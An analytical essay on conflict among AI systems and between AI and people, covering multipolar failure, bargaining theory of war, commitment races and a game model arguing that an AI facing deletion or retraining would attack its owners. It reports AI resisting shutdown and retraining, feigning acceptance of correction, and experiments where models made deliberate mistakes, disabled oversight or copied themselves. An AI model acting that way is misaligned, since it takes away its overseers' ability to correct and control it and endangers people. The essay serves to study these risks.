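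Critch and Krueger think the result would probably be fatal without such steps. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and clean water, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. They compare an arbitrary prepotent system to a randomly chosen planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. The comparison supports their point that survival wouldn't be automatic, but it probably overstates the danger, because developers don't choose their systems at random. Even two groups that fail to coordinate will usually try to make their own products useful to people.

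Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether people could deal with many powerful systems once they arrive. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. Pessimists can point to the First World War, when generals' tactics lagged behind machine guns and mustard gas, or to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Critch and Krueger conclude that it would be wise to work out solutions in advance, without trying to say which view is right. Their examples also differ in speed, since diplomats had years to protect the ozone layer and the flash crash took minutes.

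### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss and closed down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Hammond and colleagues put the temporary loss across the US stock market at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and released their final findings on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

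The staff traced the crash to one large sale on a day when investors were already nervous. According to WatersTechnology's summary of their findings, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader wanted to hedge an existing investment by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are a way of betting on the S&P 500 share index. The trader used a program that sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

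Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and hold little for long. They began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. According to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49 percent of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

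The selling program based its sales on trading volume, so all this trading could make it sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by reselling contracts to one another, it would aim to sell 1,800, although no new investor wanted to buy. Over those few seconds the index fell another 1.7 percent. Orders to buy the contracts had shrunk from 6 billion dollars at the start of the day to 58 million.

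The staff concluded that interactions between automated selling programs and trading algorithms can quickly erode liquidity, the ease with which sellers find buyers. In the passage reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), they also warn that high trading volume isn't a reliable sign of liquidity, though the selling program had in effect relied on it as one.

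*The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that the high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed, had not caused the crash and had traded in the same way on the three days before it. According to Hammond and colleagues, however, later researchers widely accept that the traders' algorithms contributed to it. Together, these findings support the argument that the safety of a system depends on what surrounds it, since the same way of trading did no such damage from Monday to Wednesday but made a crash worse on Thursday.

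The flash crash is still not a clear case of well-designed systems failing together. A program that sells billions of dollars' worth of contracts regardless of price has an obvious flaw. The damage was also easy to contain, since a temporary halt in trading gave buyers time to return. A halt works in a market because the exchange has the power to impose one and the traders' computers can't override it.

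### Harm that nobody intends

Competition can also do harm slowly. Critch and Krueger imagine Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers to her small business. Her competitors hire firms to raise their blogs in Google's search results, so she pays one to choose her page layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the firm choose her headlines, and eventually it writes everything. Alice writing her own blog was not a lasting equilibrium. Critch and Krueger fear that AI could similarly displace people from many roles, because software may be faster, make better decisions, or be easier for other software to trust. They recommend research on "human-compatible equilibria", in which nobody has much incentive to replace the human.

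In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) extends the idea to the entire economy. In his story, companies adopt AI software that manages staff and makes deals, and those that hold back lose business. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need anything from outside. People receive many cheap goods, so it is hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. By the time everyone realises that the companies are not serving human interests, nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy what people need to survive, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

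Critch tells the story several times with different details. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies, so stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more is the same.

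Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues even if one participant drops out, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant has both properties. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and anyone can walk in front. Critch notes that persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to leave it. By analogy, fixing or shutting down one AI system or company might achieve little. He therefore wants AI systems to care strongly about human survival, and he also wants the companies that use them to face less competitive pressure.

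A critic could say that the companies in this story are simply misaligned. Critch writes that their true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productivity. An AI manager that really served its shareholders would warn them about what was happening, and would protect the oxygen supply because shareholders need to breathe. Keeping people alive might also cost a rich automated economy so little that a company could do it and stay competitive.

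The story could still go wrong with obedient managers. Suppose a company's board reviews its AI manager's decisions at a weekly meeting. Rival companies abolish such meetings and move faster, so this board abolishes them too. The manager still follows its instructions, but nobody checks whether its many small decisions suit the shareholders. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings. The boards are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a more obedient manager doesn't resolve it. A more capable one might, by helping to negotiate and enforce an agreement between the companies. Critch's stories assume that such agreements fail or come too late, which is the main point in dispute.

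### Could the damage be existential?

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* sets out the general argument and the main objections to it. ("X-risk" means existential risk, here a risk to humanity's survival.) The argument is that advanced AI will create or worsen situations that drive interacting agents to outcomes they don't want. For example, a company might prefer a safer pesticide, but if it costs more, the company will lose sales to competitors that use the cheaper one. AI could help companies find pesticides that work better and whose harm is harder to trace, and competition might force all of them to use these.

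AI Impacts replies that this would make the world worse, but not obviously by enough to threaten humanity, and that it knows of no case with so bad an outcome. The historical record counts against confident predictions of disaster. The flash crash ended the same day, and even the First World War did not come close to killing everyone. But people could not have observed their own extinction, so they were bound to find no such case. Past economies and armies also needed large numbers of people, which gave even ruthless competitors a reason to keep them alive. In Critch's story, automation removes that reason. We can learn little from history about what would happen then, and the story alone is not evidence that events would unfold as it describes.

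The other counterargument is that AI could improve these situations. A competitor that is sure it will lose has little reason to keep racing, so better information about who is ahead could slow an arms race. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems could monitor agreements, act as mediators, and search through more possible compromises than people can. AI Impacts doesn't think it's obvious that the harm would outweigh these benefits.

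## Why would rational agents destroy what they could share?

The companies in Critch's story ruin their surroundings without attacking anyone. Deliberate fighting is harder to explain, because both sides can see the damage coming and could talk about how to avoid it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) calls this the central puzzle about war. Fighting uses up resources, so whatever division a war ends with, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. An explanation has to show what prevented that deal, and it isn't enough to say that both sides wanted the same territory or that no world government stopped them from fighting over it.

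### The range of possible deals

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. On average, war gives A 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and gives B 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A prefers any share above 50 to war. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 30, which means that A gets less than 70. Every share for A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both. Fearon's general formula for A's share x is

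p − c_A < x < p + c_B

where p is A's probability of winning, c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs, and everything is a fraction of the prize. The width of the range is the sum of the costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Greater strength on one side moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100.

The result assumes that both sides recognise that there is one true probability of winning, even if they don't know it. It also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize is finely divisible. Fearon treats each side as a single decision-maker who bears the costs of fighting. Leaders who gain from a war while others die in it have a simpler reason to fight, which he considers important but leaves aside.

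### Hidden strength and the incentive to bluff

The two sides may not know where the range lies. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, A knows that war would cost B either 10 or 30, but not which, and makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If B's cost is 10, B will let A have up to 70. If it is 30, war is worth only 10 to B, so B will let A have up to 90. Demanding 70 is safe. Demanding 90 gets A 90 if B's cost is high and a war worth 50 to A if it is low. With h as the probability that B's cost is high, the larger demand is worth

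90h + 50(1 − h) = 50 + 40h

Demanding 90 gives A an expected payoff of more than 70 whenever h is above one half. At h = 0.6, the expected payoff is 74, so A makes that demand and accepts a 40 percent chance of war.

B could try to prevent this by announcing that its cost is 10. But a B whose cost is 30 would also say 10, because A would then lower its demand from 90 to 70. Since both kinds of B make the same announcement, A learns nothing from it. Fearon proves that in his model, free announcements don't change the risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. A signal is convincing only if a less determined opponent would avoid sending it. Mobilising troops is an example, but such signals often increase the risk of war.

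His main example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on July 21 that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia had reason to issue them whether or not it meant to fight.

Strength can be as hard to prove as determination. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies but could not correct Russia's estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe unsupported claims, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

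Such disagreements can eliminate the range. If A and B each expect to win with probability 0.8, each values war at 70, and no division of 100 gives both 70. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would agree on the odds, so a lasting disagreement must come from private information. His argument assumes a common prior, as Aumann did. AI systems without a common prior could disagree about the odds even after telling each other everything they know.

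*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines which disputes end in fighting. In the example above, for instance, A makes the same demand in either case, and whether war follows depends on B's hidden cost.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda, applies Fearon's explanations to AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) develops the subject in a series of essays. In one of them, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton writes that AI systems might be much better than people at proving what they know about themselves. Sometimes the ability to prove something is enough to prevent conflict,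 even if it goes unused. If B could prove its cost, it would do so when the cost was 10, to keep A's demand down to 70. A could then infer from B's silence that the cost was 30, so A would never demand more than B was willing to give.

This fails if the proof reveals something dangerous, such as how a secret weapon works. Clifton suggests that each side could make a copy of itself, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what a bargain requires. But machines could also find it harder than people to be believed. Clifton notes that they lack the signs that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger. A very complex system's willingness to fight might also have no short description, so a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation, and even then could not be sure it had seen everything.

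### Promises that nobody can enforce

Sides that know all about each other can also go to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that after a few years of civil war, the fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve well, yet some of these wars continue. Hidden information also doesn't easily explain Britain's decision to fight in 1939. British leaders had become more certain about what Hitler wanted, and what they learned convinced them that they could not accept it.

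A and B could draw lots for a prize that cannot be divided, such as a throne or a holy site, with A having a 60 percent chance of winning. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war. In Clifton's version, the two sides run a war simulator that both trust and give the prize to whoever wins the simulated war. But the loser of the draw has nothing and could still fight. Powell concludes that war over an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem, meaning that the sides cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement that both prefer to war.

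Shifting power creates the same problem even when the prize is easy to divide. Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year. War is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B now but only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 next year, when A will be able to demand the entire prize. If B expects to be left with nothing, it does better to fight now.

A may be unable to offer B enough to prevent a war. Suppose the prize is a territory that yields 100 every year, the winner of a war keeps it forever, and both sides have a yearly discount factor of 0.9. A war now is worth 40 / (1 − 0.9) − 10 = 390 to B. The most A can offer for peace this year is the entire 100. From next year on, A will give B only enough to deter an attack, which is 9 a year and worth 81 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 181 to B, so B attacks.

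Both sides lose by this. If A could bind itself to leave B 40 a year forever, peace would be worth 400 to B instead of 390. A would get 600, compared with 590 from war. But once A is stronger, B cannot hold it to the promise. Fearon's condition for such a preventive war is

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the discount factor and c_B is B's cost as a fraction of one year's income. In the example, the left side is 0.81 − 0.6 = 0.21 and the right side is 0.001. If A's chance rose only to 0.65, the left side would be negative, and A could keep the peace by giving up enough this year.

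B knows exactly what A wants, and A may have no plans to attack. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will later have to accept. German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they feared how a stronger Russia would behave in the Balkans. Clifton also cites some experimental evidence, a 2017 study by Quek in which people playing a war game went to war much more often when commitments were unenforceable.

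Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of commitment problem. Fast progress in AI could produce such shifts, since it might improve a rival's chances within months, while economic growth takes decades. AI could also supply remedies that states lack. Clifton suggests that the rising side could commit not to become much stronger, or to compensate the other side. Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, much like the merger Dai proposed. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might rewrite its own goals to make its promises believable, provided others can at least partly observe those goals.

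These remedies may arrive too late. Clifton warns that AIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or inspect each other thoroughly. Even an AI that could make itself more transparent might fall dangerously behind while it did so.

Concessions can shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon finds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession greatly changes the military odds. By that test, computing power is relatively safe to bargain over, because one side can hand it over in small amounts. A secret algorithm that doubles the value of every chip is more dangerous, because the recipient gets all of it at once.

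### First strikes and the fear of them

An advantage from striking first can make peace unenforceable even if the balance of power isn't shifting. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the victim won't be alive to retaliate.

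Suppose the prize is worth 100, fighting costs each side 10, and A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will refrain from striking only if peace gives it at least 65 (75 − 10), and B will refrain only if A gets no more than 55 (45 + 10), so no division satisfies both. With a smaller advantage, such as 0.65 and 0.55, divisions that give A between 55 and 65 are still stable, but that range is only 10 wide, compared with 20 when neither side gains by striking first. Peace becomes impossible when the difference between the two probabilities is greater than the sum of the costs as a share of the prize.

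Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to narrow the bargaining range, leaving less room for bluffs and mistakes.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a situation in which neither side wants to attack. He called it the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), as Fearon notes. In the game of peace and strike, staying peaceful is a side's best choice only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

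Fear can grow when each side is unsure of the other's payoffs. Suppose that each could be one of four types, with these probabilities:

| Probability of the type | How likely peace must be for this type to stay peaceful |
|---|---|
| 10% | It always strikes |
| 15% | At least 95% |
| 30% | At least 80% |
| 45% | At least 50% |

Because a tenth of possible opponents always strike, nobody can be more than 90 percent sure that the other side will keep the peace. Some types need to be 95 percent sure, so they strike too. That lowers the chance of peace to at most 75 percent, so the next group strikes, which lowers it to 45 percent. Then even the last group, whose payoffs are those of the original game, prefers to strike. War is certain, although nine types in ten would have kept the peace if they had been sure the other side would too. If only 4 percent always struck, the chain would not start,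 and all the others could stay peaceful.

According to Fearon, Powell argued in 1989 that rational opponents don't get caught in such a spiral. Fearon finds it farfetched that two states would fail to coordinate on peace if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. But the spiral in the example also depends on uncertainty about payoffs. Talk is also less useful in this game than it seems, because even a side that is about to strike will promise peace. It gets 2 if the other side stays peaceful and only 1 if the other side strikes as well.

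AI could make first strikes either more tempting or less. Clifton notes that it may shift the balance between attack and defence in computer security and weapons, but doesn't predict the direction. An attack that takes minutes is dangerous because it leaves little time to check whether an alarm is false. Better monitoring would help. The Open Skies Treaty was meant to provide this by letting its members observe each other's military activities from the air. But an inspection that proves a system is not preparing an attack might also reveal how to attack it.

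### Threats and commitment races

An agent can also use the possibility of destruction to get what it wants. Clifton gives the following payoffs for a threat, with the target's payoff first:

| | Threaten | Don't threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Refuse | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat hurts both sides and can no longer change the target's decision. A rational threatener would then not carry it out, and a target that foresees this will ignore the threat. The threatener therefore needs to make a commitment in advance that the target can see and believe. "Threaten" in the table means that it has made one, so the target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if it refuses.

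The target can commit too. If the threatener knows that the target has bound itself to refuse, making the threat would only cost it 2. Whoever commits first therefore wins, provided that the other side finds out in time. If the threatener doesn't know whether the target has committed, and thinks it will give in with probability q, threatening pays when

5q − 2(1 − q) > 0

or when q is above 2/7. A threatener will thus take the risk even if it believes the target will probably refuse. The lower the cost of carrying out a threat, the smaller the chance of success it needs.

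Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such agents will threaten others if threats work, and will give in to credible threats if resisting would be worse for them. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver sees it, but if both throw theirs out at the same moment, they crash.

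Commitments can lead to war even when they aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that resolve to punish bullies but use slightly different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to all-out war. Even a small difference can be enough, as in the example with the prize of 100. Avoiding war saves A and B 20 between them. B thinks they should share this equally, so it commits to accepting no less than 30 + 10 = 40. A thinks they should share it in proportion to their chances of winning, so it commits to accepting no less than 50 + 12 = 62. Their demands add up to 102, which is 2 more than the prize, so they fight a war that costs 20.

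Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who could foresee this might commit carelessly, because agents in a race can gain by committing before they have thought things through. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he suggests AIs may differ. An AI might make a permanent commitment by changing its own code, which people cannot do, and a powerful one might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, only that the possibility deserves much more study.

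Letting AI agents read each other's designs could help or harm. Clifton observes that a country under close watch would find it difficult to build a doomsday device in secret, so transparency can prevent two sides from committing at the same time. But transparency also gives agents more reason to commit, just as a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

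### Would more capable agents bargain better?

The case for optimism is that war wastes resources by definition, and cleverer agents should be better at avoiding waste. Much of the theory supports this. Clifton cites a result from work with DiGiovanni showing that if agents can commit, and can disclose information on condition that the other side accepts an agreement, there is always an equilibrium that wastes nothing. But there may be several such equilibria that divide the gains differently, and the result doesn't establish how the agents will settle on one.

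An agent can protect itself against greedy demands without always fighting. Suppose war would leave A with 50, B regards 60 as A's fair share, and A demands 65. B could accept with a probability of just under two-thirds and otherwise go to war. A would then get slightly less than ⅔ × 65 + ⅓ × 50 = 60 on average, so the greedy demand would gain it nothing. This deters an A that studies B before making its demand, but not one that has already committed itself in the hope that most opponents give in. Against such an A, B's policy leads to war more than a third of the time.

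A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligence could avoid the trap by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. That would be valuable, since in the example above a disagreement over 2 destroyed 20. Researchers have proposed similar safeguards, including safe Pareto improvements, which aim to make failed bargains less destructive without changing what each side gets when bargaining succeeds.

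Intelligence also doesn't determine what an agent wants. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely but notes that training could encourage milder spite if developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents. Suppose A and B each value a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain for themselves. The range of shares for A that both prefer to war then narrows from 50–70 to about 57–63. If each valued the two equally, no division would be better than war for both.

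The optimistic argument is stronger for agents that have mastered disclosure and commitment than for those still acquiring these abilities. Clifton warns that partial improvement could make matters worse, because an agent whose threats become somewhat more believable may make more of them and have to carry some out.

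## Could humans and powerful AI systems end up in mutual attack?

The problems that could lead two AI systems to fight could also arise between an AI system and the people who own it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this conflict as a game and conclude that under present law each side would probably do best to attack. To prevent this, they propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have.

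### The payoffs under present law

The AI in the model has goals that partly conflict with people's, and it can anticipate what others will do. It is also moderately powerful, so people can't be sure of controlling it and it can't be sure of defeating them.

Under present law, this AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner. A company has good reason to use this power, because an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its current goal if the company switches it off or gives it a different goal.

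Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including retraining, and an AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing theirs. Both sides would try to make the damage permanent, since a survivor could strike back. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
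| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If neither side attacks, they get 6,000 in total. A lone attacker takes over resources that the loser would have used, but weapons, damage and the risk of a counterattack reduce the total by 1,000, so the attacker gets 5,000 and the loser gets nothing. If both attack, the losses rise to 4,000 and each side gets 1,000. That is still better than being attacked without fighting back, because Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is easier than defending. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

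This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which is itself an assumption. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken could also describe the situation. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of these games to escape.

If attacking alone were worth 2,000 to either side instead of 5,000, the game would be the earlier one of peace and strike with every payoff multiplied by 1,000, so mutual peace would be an equilibrium. Attacking alone might be worth this little if each side depended on the other. For example, the AI might need people to run power stations and replace broken chips, while the economy might need the AI's work.

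The dependence has to be mutual. A young AI may need its developer's computers, and the developer may need the AI to stay ahead of rival companies. If the AI later finds other computers to run on, a lone attack may be worth 5,000 to it again, and it would then attack regardless of what the company did. A company that foresaw this would attack too, even though its own payoffs hadn't changed and it still preferred peace.

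### Why promises do not help

Threatening to punish the AI would achieve little, because it already expects people to delete or retrain it. People could instead promise in law not to do so. Salib and Goldstein model this as a penalty that leads people to exploit the AI rather than destroy it. An AI that obeys then gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. This is an equilibrium because the AI would get only 1,000 from war, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

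This peace is strange because kinder treatment would make people less safe. If people ignored the AI instead of exploiting it, the AI could gain 5,000 by attacking. The arrangement is also fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 to obey, and people must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no promise of this kind could solve it.

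The AI would also have to believe that people would keep their promise. People give up whatever the AI gains from these rights, so they would benefit from withdrawing them later. If the AI expects that, it has reason to attack now. There is also the familiar problem of shifting power. If the AI is becoming stronger, people have reason to attack before it does.

A contract not to attack would fail too, because a successful attack would leave either nobody to sue or no court to enforce it.

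### How trade could change the game

Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Without enforceable contracts, such a deal is a small Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side gains by withholding what it promised. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain, 1 if neither does, and 5 for cheating a partner who keeps it. Once a court can award damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

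For this, an AI would need contract rights to enforce a deal, property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue for damages (tort law) to stop people from dictating terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein think voting rights are probably unnecessary. They would withhold rights to self-improvement, reproduction and extensive privacy, since an AI could use these to multiply or gain power secretly.

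Each round of trade earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but trade can continue while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace is then worth more than attacking.

This sum ignores discounting. A discounted total has a ceiling, so adding rounds may not be enough, although Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that including discounting would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. Endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000 however long it lasts. To meet the condition, players who trade once a day would have to value a payoff a year away at more than about 80 percent of the same payoff today, or about 97 percent if they trade once a week. Larger or more frequent trades would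 make the condition easier to meet, and Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of contracts.

Their model also gives a lone attacker 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. An AI that had traded for years would presumably keep its money and chips when it attacked. In the three-round example in their appendix, each round of trade is worth 4 and a lone attack is worth 10, so trading for all three rounds, which yields 12, is better than attacking. But an attacker that kept its earnings from the first two rounds would finish with 8 + 10 = 18. Both sides would then want to attack in the last round. Expecting that, they would want to attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning they would attack in the first. If attackers keep their earnings, peace therefore requires trade with no known end, and even then δ must be above 0.9994 in the main example.

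Even if trade meets these conditions, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Let R be the value of lasting peace to each side, and p the probability that the other side stays peaceful. Staying peaceful is the better choice if

pR > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1,000 / (R − 4,000)

When R is 5,001, each side must be 99.9 percent sure that the other won't attack. The required confidence falls to 50 percent when R is 6,000 and to 20 percent when it is 9,000. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a successful attack before peace is safe between players who distrust each other.

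A law granting AI systems rights could help even if it didn't change the payoffs, by showing each side what to expect of the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still force AI systems to work for them. People would lose something by giving up that advantage, so doing so would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade discourages conflict, but neither side in these cases could expect to eliminate the other and do all of its work, as a powerful AI system might.

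### What if the AI becomes much stronger?

Trade can keep the peace only if people have something to offer an AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer even if AI became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. They imagine a lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour but charges only 300 dollars. The lawyer hires the accountant, because doing the work herself would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing power for more valuable work.

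But the argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. If energy were scarce, the AI would use less of it by doing the work itself than by having people do it, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that an AI would pay people enough to live on.

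An AI could also become powerful enough to win quickly, without risk and without damaging anything it wanted, and it would then have little to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to remain below that level for some time, but they accept that rights would make no difference to a system that reached it.

### Who are the players?

The model treats humanity as one player and AI as another. Salib and Goldstein defend treating AI as one player by arguing that millions of copies of the first human-level AI could act as a single agent if they shared a goal and could coordinate. But copies that serve different users may not share a goal, and rival companies may also build human-level AI.

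A larger number of AIs could make peace more stable. According to the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a small player among many has an interest in upholding the system that lets it cooperate with the others. An AI that attacked people might also have to fight other AIs that profited from trading with them. But having more AIs also means having more possible attackers. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 1 percent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 percent. The outcome would depend on whether the others could contain an attacker.

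Humanity is even less like a single player. A company that shuts down an AI keeps the benefits, while anyone who might come to the company's aid shares the risk of retaliation. A single company may therefore attack and start a conflict when most people would prefer peace. This strengthens the case for legal limits on what companies can do.

### An AI that accepts correction

Another objection is that developers could build an AI that doesn't mind being switched off or retrained. The first table gives the AI 0 when people "attack" it, but this AI would value that outcome more highly. If the value were above 1,000, the AI would rather accept correction than fight.

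This would not be enough to make the AI safe, because it could still gain 5,000 by attacking people who left it alone. It would also have to see no gain in taking control. An AI that met both conditions would have no reason to attack, and retraining it would count as ordinary maintenance rather than an attack.

The objection doesn't show a mistake in the game's logic, because Salib and Goldstein consider only AI whose goals conflict with people's. They argue that developers don't yet know how to reliably prevent such conflicts. They also cite experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that they would be replaced by systems with different goals. Some models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight or tried to copy themselves to other computers. The experiments show that resistance is possible, but not that it is inevitable.

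Developers may also find it hard to tell which kind of AI they have, because a hostile system could pretend to accept correction. Retraining would be harmless if the AI were sincere but might provoke an attack if it were pretending. Giving AIs a legal right to sue over deletion or forced retraining could also make it harder for developers to fix an AI that would have cooperated.

### Could rights strengthen a hostile AI?

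An AI that can own property could spend its earnings on more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights increase the danger only if they turn a moderately powerful AI into one that no longer has anything to fear from people or to gain from trading with them. They add that conflict is practically certain in their model without rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

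Delaying conflict could still be disastrous. Suppose people have a 30 percent chance of losing an immediate conflict but would certainly lose a later one against a stronger AI. If immediate conflict is certain without AI rights, granting them reduces the risk of losing only if lasting peace is more than 70 percent likely. If that conflict is only 50 percent likely, the risk without rights is 15 percent, and lasting peace would have to be more than 85 percent likely. The case for rights is therefore much weaker for anyone who doubts that conflict is the default.

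Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI from improving itself without human oversight or from investing in weapons, and could require it to record how it used its computing power. Violations could be punished with fines because the rights would give the AI something to lose. The size of a fine would depend on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, since the violation might do no immediate damage.

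Governments could also make an attack less worthwhile for an AI. Even an off switch that only sometimes worked would help, as would a system that crippled the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. But governments can enforce these duties only while they remain strong enough to punish violations. An AI that gained enough power in secret could ignore the fines, just as it could ignore a contract not to attack.

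### The race between states

Governments competing to build powerful AI face a similar game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China. In a single round, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is each side's dominant strategy. Repeating the game makes the outcome worse in Root's model, whereas it brings peace in Salib and Goldstein's. New weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes add to the instability. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers to both countries, such as misuse of AI or AI with the wrong goals.

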